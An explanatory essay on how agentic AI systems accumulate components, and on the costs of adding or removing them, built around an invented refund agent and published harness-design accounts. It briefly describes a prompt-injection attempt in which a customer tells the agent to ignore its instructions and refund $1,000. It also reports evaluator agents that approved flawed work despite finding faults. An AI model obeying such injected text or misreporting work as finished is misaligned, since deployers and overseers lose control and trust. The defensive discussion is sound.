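# How agentic AI systems accumulate components, and what this does to prediction, testing and accountability

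## What an agentic AI system is made of and how it grows

An agentic AI system consists of a language model and the software around it, which together choose and carry out actions towards a goal over many steps. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agentic system asked to fix a crashing program reads the files, runs the program, changes the code and runs it again, and continues until the crash is gone or it reaches a limit. Companies use these systems to write software, answer customers and automate office work.

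Most agentic AI systems start with a model and a tool or two, then grow as the team finds faults and adds parts to fix them. Each addition usually has a good reason, but the whole system can still be hard to predict and test. When it does harm, it can be hard to tell which part went wrong and which of several companies should be held responsible.

The terms "agent" and "agentic system" have no settled definitions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reserves "agentic system" for several agents working together. *Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the term for everything from a fixed sequence of model calls (a "workflow") to a model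 that directs its own work (an "agent"). The broader usage suits systems that grow, because adding a second agent to the first does not create a different kind of system.

The harness is everything in the system except the model: prompts, tools, memory, control code and settings. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) hold that the model and harness always act as a pair. They cite a coding benchmark on which one model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. A component is any separable part of the system, including the model, that a team can add, change or remove.

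### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool with certain inputs. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool request.

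The model only produces text. When an agent "issues a refund", the model writes the name of a refund tool and an amount, and other software moves the money. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) also distinguishes what the model executes from what the surrounding system executes. A harness can therefore refuse to act on what the model wrote.

In Codex, each call to the model starts afresh, so the harness must resend the history each time, and the prompt grows with every tool result. Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. *Phronix* (2026) points out that the harness determines what the model sees at a given step. A bad decision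 may therefore result from the model's poor judgement or from the harness dropping a fact at an earlier step.

### Eight kinds of component

The *model* reads the context and proposes the next step. *Tools* are functions the harness can run when the model calls them, such as looking up a record or making a payment. *Retrieval* fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input. *Memory* is information the system stores and reuses in later steps or sessions. A *planner* turns a goal into a list of steps or a specification.

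The other three appear once a system uses more than one model, or one model in more than one role. A *sub-agent* is a model instance that does part of a task, with its own instructions, tools and context window. An *orchestrator* divides work among sub-agents and combines their results. An *evaluator* checks another component's output before the system uses it.

These names describe functions, and a single piece of software may perform several of them. Retrieval often reaches the model through a search tool. Codex offers planning as a tool. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, one agent can serve as a tool for another, and the same model can act as planner and evaluator under two prompts.

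Gertler and colleagues divide the system differently. They separate the sandbox, which sets the technical limits on what an agent can reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do within those limits without asking, because either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent in a sound sandbox can still destroy the files in its own workspace. The eightfold scheme places both in the harness's control code and settings.

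### A refund agent, part by part

OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it calls for judgement about exceptions. Anthropic's guide also lists customer support as suitable work, including issuing refunds. OpenAI's *Builder Bootcamp*, a training session for developers, starts with a support agent that looks up and cancels orders, then adds routing, delegation and automated checks. The shop in the following example is invented, but its parts are standard.

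Suppose an online kitchen equipment shop's first agent consists of a model, a page of instructions, an order-lookup tool and a refund tool. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model calls the lookup tool, which shows that the kettle arrived four days ago. The instructions allow refunds for damage within 30 days, so the model calls the refund tool and then generates a reply to the customer. This takes three calls to the model and two to the tools.

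**Retrieval.** The shop shortens the return period for sale items to 14 days, but nobody updates the agent's instructions, so it still refunds sale items returned on day 25. The engineers then connect the agent to the folder of policy documents. The harness searches the folder and gives the model the best-matching passages. Because the model's input now includes text selected by a search ranking, an obsolete page left in the folder can determine whether a customer gets a refund.

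**Another tool.** Some customers say their parcel never came, and the shop's records show only that it left the warehouse. The engineers add an outside vendor's tracking tool, which returns the carrier's scans. The agent now depends on data whose meaning the shop does not control. For example, "delivered" may mean that the driver left the box with a neighbour.

**Memory.** The agent promises a customer a refund once the parcel has been returned, but when the customer gets in touch a week later, it has no record of the promise. The engineers therefore have the system write a short note after each conversation and load it the next time that customer appears. The agent now has a state that outlasts the conversation. A mistaken note, such as one recording a promise nobody made, will affect every later exchange with that customer, and a tester trying to reproduce the agent's behaviour now needs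 the notes as well as the message.

**A planner.** A customer returns one pan from a set of three that she bought with a voucher. The agent refunds the pan's full price and only then discovers the voucher. With a planner, the system first writes out the steps: identify the items, confirm that the parcel has arrived, work out the amount, and pay. Later steps follow this plan, so a wrong assumption in it can carry through to the payment. Zhu and colleagues list such cascading errors among the main risks of multi-step planning. The system also needs a way to decide when new facts justify a new plan.

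**Sub-agents.** By now the instructions cover returns, warranties, missing parcels and vouchers, and the model sometimes issues store credit when the shop owes cash. OpenAI advises splitting an agent at about this point, when it keeps choosing the wrong tool and clearer tool descriptions have not helped. Overlap between tools matters more than their number, since some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones. The shop creates one sub-agent to examine evidence, another to apply policy and a third to protect revenue. The advantage, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, is that a sub-agent does its reading in its own context window and returns only a summary. But the summary leaves things out, so the model that approves the refund may never see the photograph of the kettle.

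The evidence sub-agent recommends a refund and the revenue sub-agent blocks it. IMDA uses this clash as an example of conflict between agents with different goals. The customer receives two contradictory emails, so the engineers add an **orchestrator** above the sub-agents to assign work and settle on one answer. This introduces new decisions about which sub-agents to consult and which recommendation to follow. In Claude Code, the main model decides when to delegate by reading a short description of each sub-agent. If a shop's orchestrator works this way, editing one of those descriptions can change which sub-agents handle a case.

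The shop adds an **evaluator** after someone types into the complaint box that the agent should ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. This is nearly word for word the example attack in OpenAI's guide. Before the refund tool runs, a second model compares the proposed refund with the policy, and a fixed rule holds back large amounts. The evaluator can approve a refund, block it or send it back for another attempt, and any of these decisions can be wrong. If it reads the same outdated policy page as the agent, it will approve the agent's mistake.

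The cracked kettle case now involves an orchestrator, a planner, three sub-agents and an evaluator, most of which read text that another component wrote. Most of these components are likely to stay. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, warns that developers of badly structured systems add features anywhere and rarely remove them, even when they are obsolete.

### Who supplies the parts

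The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the assembled system to use. It may have built rather little of it. IMDA draws a chain that runs from model developers through platform, tooling and system providers to the deployer and the end users. For the refund agent the division might look like this:

| Part | Likely supplier | What can change without the shop's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer, often through a cloud host | The model's version and its availability |
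| Control code for the loop | A framework vendor or open-source project | Behaviour after an upgrade |
| Order lookup and refunds | In-house engineers, with a payment company behind them | The payment company's rules |
| Parcel tracking | Outside tool vendor | The tool's description and the meaning of its data |
| Retrieval | Cloud host for the search, the returns team for the documents | The search ranking and the policy pages |
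| Memory | Cloud host for storage, the agent itself for the notes | The notes, after every conversation |
| Planner, sub-agents, orchestrator | In-house engineers or a contractor, using the developer's model | The model underneath |
| Evaluator | In-house risk team or a security vendor | The vendor's detection rules |

One firm may fill several of these rows. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, and OpenAI's developer course *Building agents* presents models, tools, memory and orchestration as parts of a single platform. Buying everything from one supplier leaves fewer places where different suppliers' components meet, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an application built around one model's peculiarities is hard to move to another. Mixing suppliers, however, creates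 gaps in protection. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so a shop would be wrong to assume that the label "sandboxed" covers the tracking tool.

Knowledge is spread out in the same way. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best what they will do with a system but may know nothing about the failure modes others identified further up the chain, and no single actor has complete knowledge. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that each party controls different components. Knowledge and control can also be divided within one company. IMDA describes a case at the consultancy PwC Singapore in which one person owns the use of a report-drafting system, a risk team advises on controls, a development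 team builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use the drafts check them.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The word can mean that repeated runs give different results. If someone sends the cracked-kettle message a hundred times with the same order record, the agent might pay 97 times and ask for a photograph three times. Language models generate text by sampling, which allows for chance variation. A small early difference can change which tool the model calls and therefore all the input it receives afterwards. Anyone with the money to repeat the run can measure this variation.

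It can also mean that the system does something nobody foresaw in a situation nobody tried. *AI Insights* gives the example of an order dated 29 February. An agent might mishandle that date the same way every time and still surprise the shop. Repeating the old tests will not reveal the problem, because none of them contains the date.

It can also mean that behaviour changed after an update. Gertler and colleagues describe how harnesses change between releases, between runs and, where agents can edit their own tools or settings, within a run. This can happen even if the shop changes nothing. Frameworks for building agents often break compatibility with their own earlier versions, and an outside tool server can alter its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Claude Code picks up an edited sub-agent file within seconds, with no restart. Tests run on one configuration, however many,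 do not cover the configuration that replaces it.

### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

Suppose the refund agent refunds $900 for an espresso machine returned two months late. Retrieval supplied the obsolete policy page, the model followed it, and the evaluator checked the payment against the same page. The question "Who was responsible?" then has at least four meanings.

A component, including software, is a cause of the payment if the failure would not have happened had that component behaved differently. By this test, the old page, the search ranking, the model and the evaluator are all causes.

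Only a person or an organisation that could have known better and acted otherwise can be blamed. That might be the employee who left the page in the folder, the manager who never assigned anyone to clear the folder out, or no one. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) blurs the distinction between software and those who can be blamed when it makes the "AI agent", meaning the coordinating software, responsible for rejecting false results from tools. Whoever runs that software has to answer for any false result it passes on.

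A person or company can be legally liable, meaning they must pay or face a penalty, without being to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act divides regulatory duties differently, among providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems and deployers, and that a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

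The people affected by a decision are owed an explanation, sometimes from a party that didn't cause the error. If the tracking vendor's bad data leads the agent to refuse a valid claim, the customer will still turn to the shop for reasons and for a way to challenge the decision. IMDA places the duty to explain on deployers, who remain accountable for what their agents do and should give users enough information to hold them accountable. To meet this duty, the shop needs a trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from the run. Alglave separates accountability from contestability (a workable route to challenge a decision) and redress (a workable route to get it corrected), and a shop could offer accountability without the other two.

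There are three competing views on how to respond to this growth. One is that builders should keep adding components, another is that they should remove them, and the third is that the main danger lies in how components interact. Supporters of these views disagree about whether additions improve the whole system, whether tests can predict how it will behave, whether anyone can trace a failure to the component that caused it, and who should answer for a failure to which many parties contributed.

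## The case for adding components

On its own, a language model has no information from after its training, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and is unreliable at evaluating its own work. A company that rents a model from a developer can rarely fix these weaknesses in the model itself, but it can change the system around it. Engineers can add a component to compensate for each weakness, then inspect, test or replace that component without retraining the model.

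### Retrieval and tools

Training stores a model's knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in this form is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. When the kitchen shop cut its return period for sale items to 14 days, the model's weights stayed the same. Retrieval keeps facts like this in documents, which anyone in the returns team can edit.

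The search part of the system scores each document against the request and turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a plain model gives P(y | x), the probability of an answer y to a request x. With retrieval the answer also depends on a document d, and the system adds up over the documents it might fetch:

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

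Suppose a customer wants to return a sale item on day 20, which the current policy forbids. The search gives the current policy page a probability of 0.8 and an obsolete page 0.2. The model correctly refuses 95% of the time when given the current page and 10% of the time when given the old one. The system is therefore right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78% of the time. Of the 22 percentage points of error, 18 come from the old page and 4 from the model misreading the current one. An engineer can conclude that deleting the old page will help more than buying a better model. Errors can't be separated this way in a model without retrieval. Simpler systems put the best-matching passages into the prompt together instead of computing this weighted sum.

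The technique dates from 2020. REALM trained a model and its search system together, and the paper that popularised "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) had a model write answers using passages from Wikipedia. In 2022, RETRO showed that a model with a large external store of text could match larger models, so retrieval can partly substitute for model size.

Retrieval has since changed from a fixed first step into something a model does repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account of the Claude assistant's research feature, contrasts the older method of fetching the passages most similar to the query with a search in which each result shapes the next. Harnesses also use retrieval on their own contents. Anthropic's later guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a search tool that lets the model look up tool descriptions as it needs them.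 This uses up to 85% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than loading every description at the start, and it helps the model choose the right tool.

Tools can supply information that stored text cannot, such as the current state of a customer's order. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes some influential early designs. In MRKL (2022), the model passed searches, calculations and database queries to specialised modules. In ReAct (2022), the model alternated between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool, using each result in its next piece of reasoning. In Toolformer (2023), a model learned from a few demonstrations when calling a tool would help. Codex's loop is much like ReAct's.

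A tool's usefulness depends on the text that describes it to the model. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote its description. Agents given the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time than agents given the old one, because they avoided most of the mistakes. That figure compares two descriptions of the same tool, so it doesn't show how much having the tool helps. Many tasks, though, clearly require a particular tool. As Anthropic points out, an agent that searches the web won't find information that exists only in a company's chat system.

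### Memory and planning

The strongest recent figure for adding memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without instructions in words. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which works the same way for every provider's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Presumably an agent without its earlier reasoning has to keep working out again how the environment works. However, the adapter is specific to OpenAI and may differ from the standard harness in other ways too.

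This is memory within a single attempt. Memory that carries lessons from one job to the next has a weaker record. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford and Northeastern project on organising AI agents, cites evidence that agents often fail to carry over what they learn even when they have a memory system. The shop's customer notes are a simpler use of memory, since the system only has to retrieve a fact that somebody wrote down.

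Planning addresses a different weakness, which is that a model choosing one step at a time can commit itself before it has seen the whole problem. The refund agent did this when it paid the full price of a pan and then found the voucher. Nowaczyk connects planning with an older approach to agent design, the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent sticks to an adopted plan while conditions hold and reconsiders only when a defined trigger occurs. This makes the agent steadier, since one that replans at every small surprise is harder to predict and wastes effort changing direction.

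A written plan also survives the loss of the text around it. The harness in Anthropic's research system cuts off the context once it passes 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start. There is less evidence for planning by itself than for memory. The lead agent plans by reasoning at length before it acts. In Anthropic's tests, letting the model do this improved its reasoning, efficiency and instruction-following, but the company gives no figures. Anthropic has also built a coding harness with a separate planner, generator and evaluator.

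### Sub-agents and Anthropic's research system

Sub-agents are the most expensive of these additions, and Anthropic's research system is the example their supporters cite most readily. A lead agent plans an approach to the user's question and creates sub-agents to research different parts of it at the same time. It then uses their findings to decide whether more research is needed. Once the system has enough information, it passes the findings to a citation agent, which matches the statements in the report to their sources.

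Much of the engineering went into delegation. Early versions gave sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead agent now has to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task. Early versions also created as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so Anthropic's engineers wrote scaling rules into the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

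A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in the sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the larger system divided up the list and found them. Anthropic also reports that running three to five sub-agents in parallel, each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

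In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent token use at 3.75. Anthropic openly connects the gain to this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. So the 90.2% gain comes partly from using more computation, and it doesn't show how the same single agent would have performed with the same number of tokens. Later researchers have run comparisons that control for this difference.

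Epoch AI defends sub-agents as a practical way to use a bigger token budget. It argues that spending the same number of tokens in one context window would have required models to handle much longer inputs than they could in 2025. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because Anthropic's later guide says that compaction and similar methods let a single agent keep working over much longer stretches.

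That guide also estimates that multi-agent designs typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single-agent ones for equivalent tasks. The earlier figure of 15 was relative to an ordinary chat, so the two estimates do not conflict. Multi-agent designs use the extra tokens to copy context into several windows, send messages between agents and write summaries at each handover. Anthropic finds the extra tokens worthwhile in three situations: when material from one part of a job would clutter the context for another, when parts of the job can run in parallel, and when specialised agents would be better at choosing tools or keeping to their tasks.

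The guide's example of clutter is similar to the refund agent. A support agent looks up an order, receives more than 2,000 tokens of purchases and shipping details, and then has to diagnose a technical fault with all of that in its context. If a sub-agent does the lookup, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. The main agent then has less to sift through, but the total cost may well rise because the sub-agent still has to read the full record. The guide's example of specialisation is a system that connects a customer database, a marketing service and a messaging service. A single agent with over 40 tools confuses similar operations on different platforms. Dividing the tools among specialists resolves those errors if the orchestrator sends each request to the right specialist.

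### Evaluators

A system that keeps working on its first idea is unlikely to detect that the idea is wrong. Lattimer and colleagues use the term "idea basin" for the line of reasoning that a simple system settles into and does not escape. Adding agents does not automatically help, because collaborating agents tend to converge too early on the same approach.

They tested a remedy on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 of them (35%) when its instances worked independently, 13 (57%) when they worked as a team of four, and 18 (78%) in a "phased organization", which explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer. This is a large improvement from reorganising copies of one model, though the sample is small. The phased organization changed both the plan of work and the amount of checking, so its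 21-point gain over the plain team reflects the two changes together.

Checking is better suited to a separate agent than most work is. When agents divide a project by role, with one to plan, one to write and one to test, each handover loses some of the reasons behind earlier decisions, but a verifier needs few of them. Anthropic's guide recommends giving the verifier the finished work, explicit success criteria and the tools to run its tests.

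Verifiers typically fail by approving work after only one or two tests pass. The guide recommends instructing the verifier to run the full set of tests and to include inputs that should fail. A harder problem is that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes, as Lattimer and colleagues note, so a second copy of the model is a less independent reviewer than a second person would be. Anthropic adds that stronger orchestrators can increasingly judge their sub-agents' work without a separate verifier. It still recommends one when the orchestrator is weak, when checking needs special tools, or when the builder wants a checkpoint that the system cannot skip.

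### Components as a means of control

That last reason has little to do with performance. A builder may want a separate checker because it makes the system easier to govern, and the same argument applies to components in general. The argument goes back to a 2024 essay on "compound AI systems" on the Berkeley AI Research blog, from which Databricks' *What Are Compound AI Systems?* takes its definition of the term: systems that tackle AI tasks by combining multiple interacting components. Engineers can put a limit or a check wherever one component passes something to another, and they have no comparable place to put one inside a single model.

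Nowaczyk argues more generally that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property". Models matter, he says, but even the best will behave inconsistently and be hard to audit without the right structure around them. His example is an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. After an alert that one vehicle is overheating, the planner, a generative model, suggests that recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch detailed temperature maps, simulate the battery under current conditions and, if the risk is high enough, reduce the vehicle's power.

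The proposal then has to pass through several other components before anything happens to the vehicle. A verifier compares the explanation with known kinds of failure and the proposed actions with company policy. A router turns each action into a call to a specific tool, in a fixed format, and an execution gateway checks the values and runs the simulation in isolation. A supervisor component can authorise the reduction in power, which is reversible, only after these steps. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, the system takes no action and alerts a human.

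*Narrow permissions* limit the damage a bad decision can do. The vehicle agent can read measurements and run simulations, but it can change a vehicle only in reversible ways and within a cap. The kitchen shop could similarly use a refund tool that never refunds more than the customer paid.

*Checked interfaces* catch malformed or forbidden requests between components. The refund tool might accept only an existing order number and an amount in dollars, and reject everything else with an error the model can act on. The tool can also be "idempotent", meaning that sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, the customer still gets only one refund.

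Contained faults are easier to diagnose and repair. Nowaczyk argues that a planner may hallucinate, but the router can refuse the resulting call, and engineers can use the record of that refusal to find where the trouble started. They can then strengthen the verifier without changing the planner, or secure the gateway without changing the memory.

The vehicle agent is an illustration, so it shows that such a design is coherent but not how well the checks would work in use. Some checks are also more reliable than others. A cap on refunds applies no matter what text the model produces. A format check rejects a refund amount written as "nine hundred" but accepts a correctly formatted refund of $900 that the shop does not owe. Catching that error takes a component that can interpret the refund policy, usually another model, which can also make mistakes. Nowaczyk himself observes that in designs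 that combine fast reactions with slower planning, failures usually stem from poor coordination between the layers, such as unclear authority, more than from either layer alone.

### Capability in networks of agents

Some researchers go much further and expect the most capable AI to be a network. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Bratton and colleagues locate the network's intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", and hold that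 a good orchestration harness can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. If that is right, improving the harness makes the system itself more intelligent.

Two of the three had set out the reasoning at more length that March in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let people accumulate knowledge that no individual had to rediscover, and writing and bureaucracy extended the process. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy they helped to run. Evans et al. think AI agents will need their own institutions, with defined roles that work whoever fills them, like judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom.

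The historical part is an analogy, and it doesn't show whether a given company should add a fifth agent to its refund system. Evans and colleagues also have experimental evidence from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They report that these models simulate debates between different perspectives in their written reasoning without being trained to, and that this conversational structure accounts for their advantage in accuracy on hard problems. They tested the explanation by deliberately prompting and amplifying the conversation. The evidence makes a good case that disagreement aids reasoning, but it supports their conclusion less directly than they suggest, because a builder has less need for separate agents if one model can produce the disagreement by itself.

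Epoch AI's forecast falls somewhere in between. Epoch AI expected more systems to use several agents, because parallel work saves time and improves results on hard problems, but it expected the hand-written instructions that coordinate them to disappear. In Anthropic's research system, for example, engineers fixed the agents' roles and wrote guidance on how many to create. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase that users added to their requests until training made it unnecessary. It expected developers to train models to decide how many sub-agents to create, how to divide a task and how to settle conflicts.

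Epoch AI concedes that the gains depend on tasks that split into pieces with little shared context, and that the proportion of such tasks is an open question. It believes that most economically valuable work qualifies and gives coding as its main example. But two months earlier, Anthropic had written that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. A year later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported more specifically that agents cooperate efficiently when one calls another like a tool, with a well-defined input and output, but struggle to deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Those findings favour an orchestrator with sub-agents over the freer societies that Bratton and colleagues have in mind, at least for now.

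Even if models are eventually trained to do a component's work, the component may still have been worth building. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats innovations in compound systems as early indicators of what frontier models will later be able to do. A team that adds a planner today can offer its customers planning before a model can plan unaided.

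### Why each addition makes sense to the builder

The team that maintains a refund agent bases its decision on much narrower evidence than this. A customer complains that the agent forgot a promise, and the complaint comes with a name, a date and a conversation that an engineer can read. The missing component is obvious, and someone can build a simple version of it, rerun the failed conversation and check whether the fault is gone.

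The test can be simple. Anthropic's engineers began with about 20 queries that represented real use, and they advise other teams not to wait until they have hundreds. They explain that early in development, a single change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that is a rise from 6 successes to 16, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A manager who sees such a result has good reason to approve the change.

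The same 20 queries are of little use for detecting a small harm. If a new memory component spoils 3% of the conversations that used to go well, the test will contain, on average, only about half a spoiled conversation. The engineers also chose the queries to show whether the agent now keeps its promises, so few are likely to involve a customer with a false note in the system's memory. Such notes take weeks to accumulate. By the time one causes a wrong refund, the shop may have added a planner and two sub-agents that also read the note.

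Anthropic writes openly about these later problems. Every additional agent is another possible point of failure and another set of prompts to maintain, and small changes to a lead agent can unpredictably alter how its sub-agents behave. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest design that works and adding complexity only when evidence supports it. The shop's team could reply that it followed this advice every time, since it had evidence for the memory, the planner and each sub-agent. An engineer who had objected to any of them would have been asking the shop to leave a known complaint unanswered to avoid problems that nobody could yet describe.

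## The case for removing components

The kitchen shop's engineers had a good reason for each part they added, but most of those reasons depended on the model they were using at the time. If engineers add a part because the model can't do something, the part loses its purpose when the next model can. It usually stays in the system anyway, where it costs money, adds delay and needs maintenance.

Between 2024 and 2025, coding agents added a component and then began to drop it. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) recalls that in 2024 many large models were bad at writing correctly formatted edits to a file. Builders had the large model describe the change in words and passed the description to a small "edit apply model", which rewrote the whole file. This was more reliable than direct editing, but the small model sometimes misread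 a slightly ambiguous description and made the wrong change. By mid-2025, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one step, which removed the risk of misreading a description.

### Anthropic's coding harness

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (Prithvi Rajasekaran, March 2026) gives the fullest account of a builder removing components from a harness. The harness was meant to let Claude build complete applications from a request of a few sentences, working for hours without human help.

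Two weaknesses limited the agents' performance. First, models lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to finish early when it seemed to be nearing its limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop this, so an earlier harness used context resets, which clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the last one. Second, agents asked to grade their own work praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

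Rajasekaran built a system of three agents. The planner expanded the short request into a full product specification. He prompted it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would carry through to everything built afterwards. The generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. The evaluator operated the running application through a browser, as a user would, and graded it against several criteria. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one sprint, on a game's level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

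The evaluator itself needed a good deal of work. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the application. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. Prompt wording also had unintended effects in a related experiment on web page design, where a line in the grading criteria about "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look.

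Rajasekaran gave the full harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The single agent produced something that looked reasonable, but the game didn't work because the characters on the screen didn't respond to any input. The harness cost over 20 times as much. It planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a character sank into a platform and a wall was too high to jump.

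The comparison covers one request, with one run of each system described, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The difference between a working game and a broken one is more than a matter of taste, but the comparison can't show which added parts were responsible, or what the single agent would have done with 20 times the budget.

Rajasekaran had already dropped one component, the resets, because Opus 4.5 largely lacked the context anxiety of Sonnet 4.5. Each build now ran as one continuous session with compaction. Rajasekaran next cut the harness radically and tried some new ideas at the same time, but the smaller harness could not match the original's results. Because so much had changed at once, it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. After that, Rajasekaran removed one component at a time and looked at the effect of each removal.

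Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the sprints were removed next. The new model could build for over two hours without the job being divided into sprints. The planner stayed, because without it the generator began building straight away and attempted too little. The evaluator also stayed, but it now checked the application at the end instead of after every sprint. In a test build of a music production program, which took about four hours and $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

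Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could do more alone than Opus 4.5, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on some jobs that had previously needed one. Rajasekaran doesn't report running the game request again on the simplified harness, so the account is better evidence that the new model could work without sprints than that removing them did not worsen the results.

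Rajasekaran's principle is that each part of a harness "encodes an assumption" about something the model cannot do alone. The assumption may have been wrong from the start, or it may have become wrong with a newer model. The shop's planner, for example, rests on the assumption that without it the model would pay a refund before looking for a voucher. The principle applies better to planners, resets and sprints than to retrieval, because even a much better model lacks information about policies that changed after its training.

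### What an outdated component costs

An unnecessary part can also limit a better model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the old context resets as "dead weight" and recommends that builders keep asking what they can stop doing. One of its examples is a harness that puts every tool result into the model's context, even when the model needs only one column of a large table. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool results itself, its score on the BrowseComp web-search test rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This filtering requires a tool for running code, so the system may not have fewer parts, but the harness no longer makes a decision that the model can make better.

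A fixed time limit can do similar damage. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) gave two Claude models a software build that takes 35 seconds. The models succeeded in one of four runs when the harness stopped every command after 20 seconds, and in all four when they could choose the limit themselves. Alfred and Bob designed this task to expose the limit. On their ordinary tasks, both harnesses passed everything, and the simpler one was cheaper and faster.

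In *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, written for Anthropic's developer blog, Martin (2026) illustrates the general claim with two curves of performance against the amount of structure in a harness. The newer model's curve peaks higher and with less structure, so a harness that was right for the old model constrains the new one. The curves are conceptual, but some measurements are consistent with them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found that the accuracy advantage of multi-agent systems narrows as models improve. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that sub-agents added less to a newer OpenAI model, which checked more of its own work.

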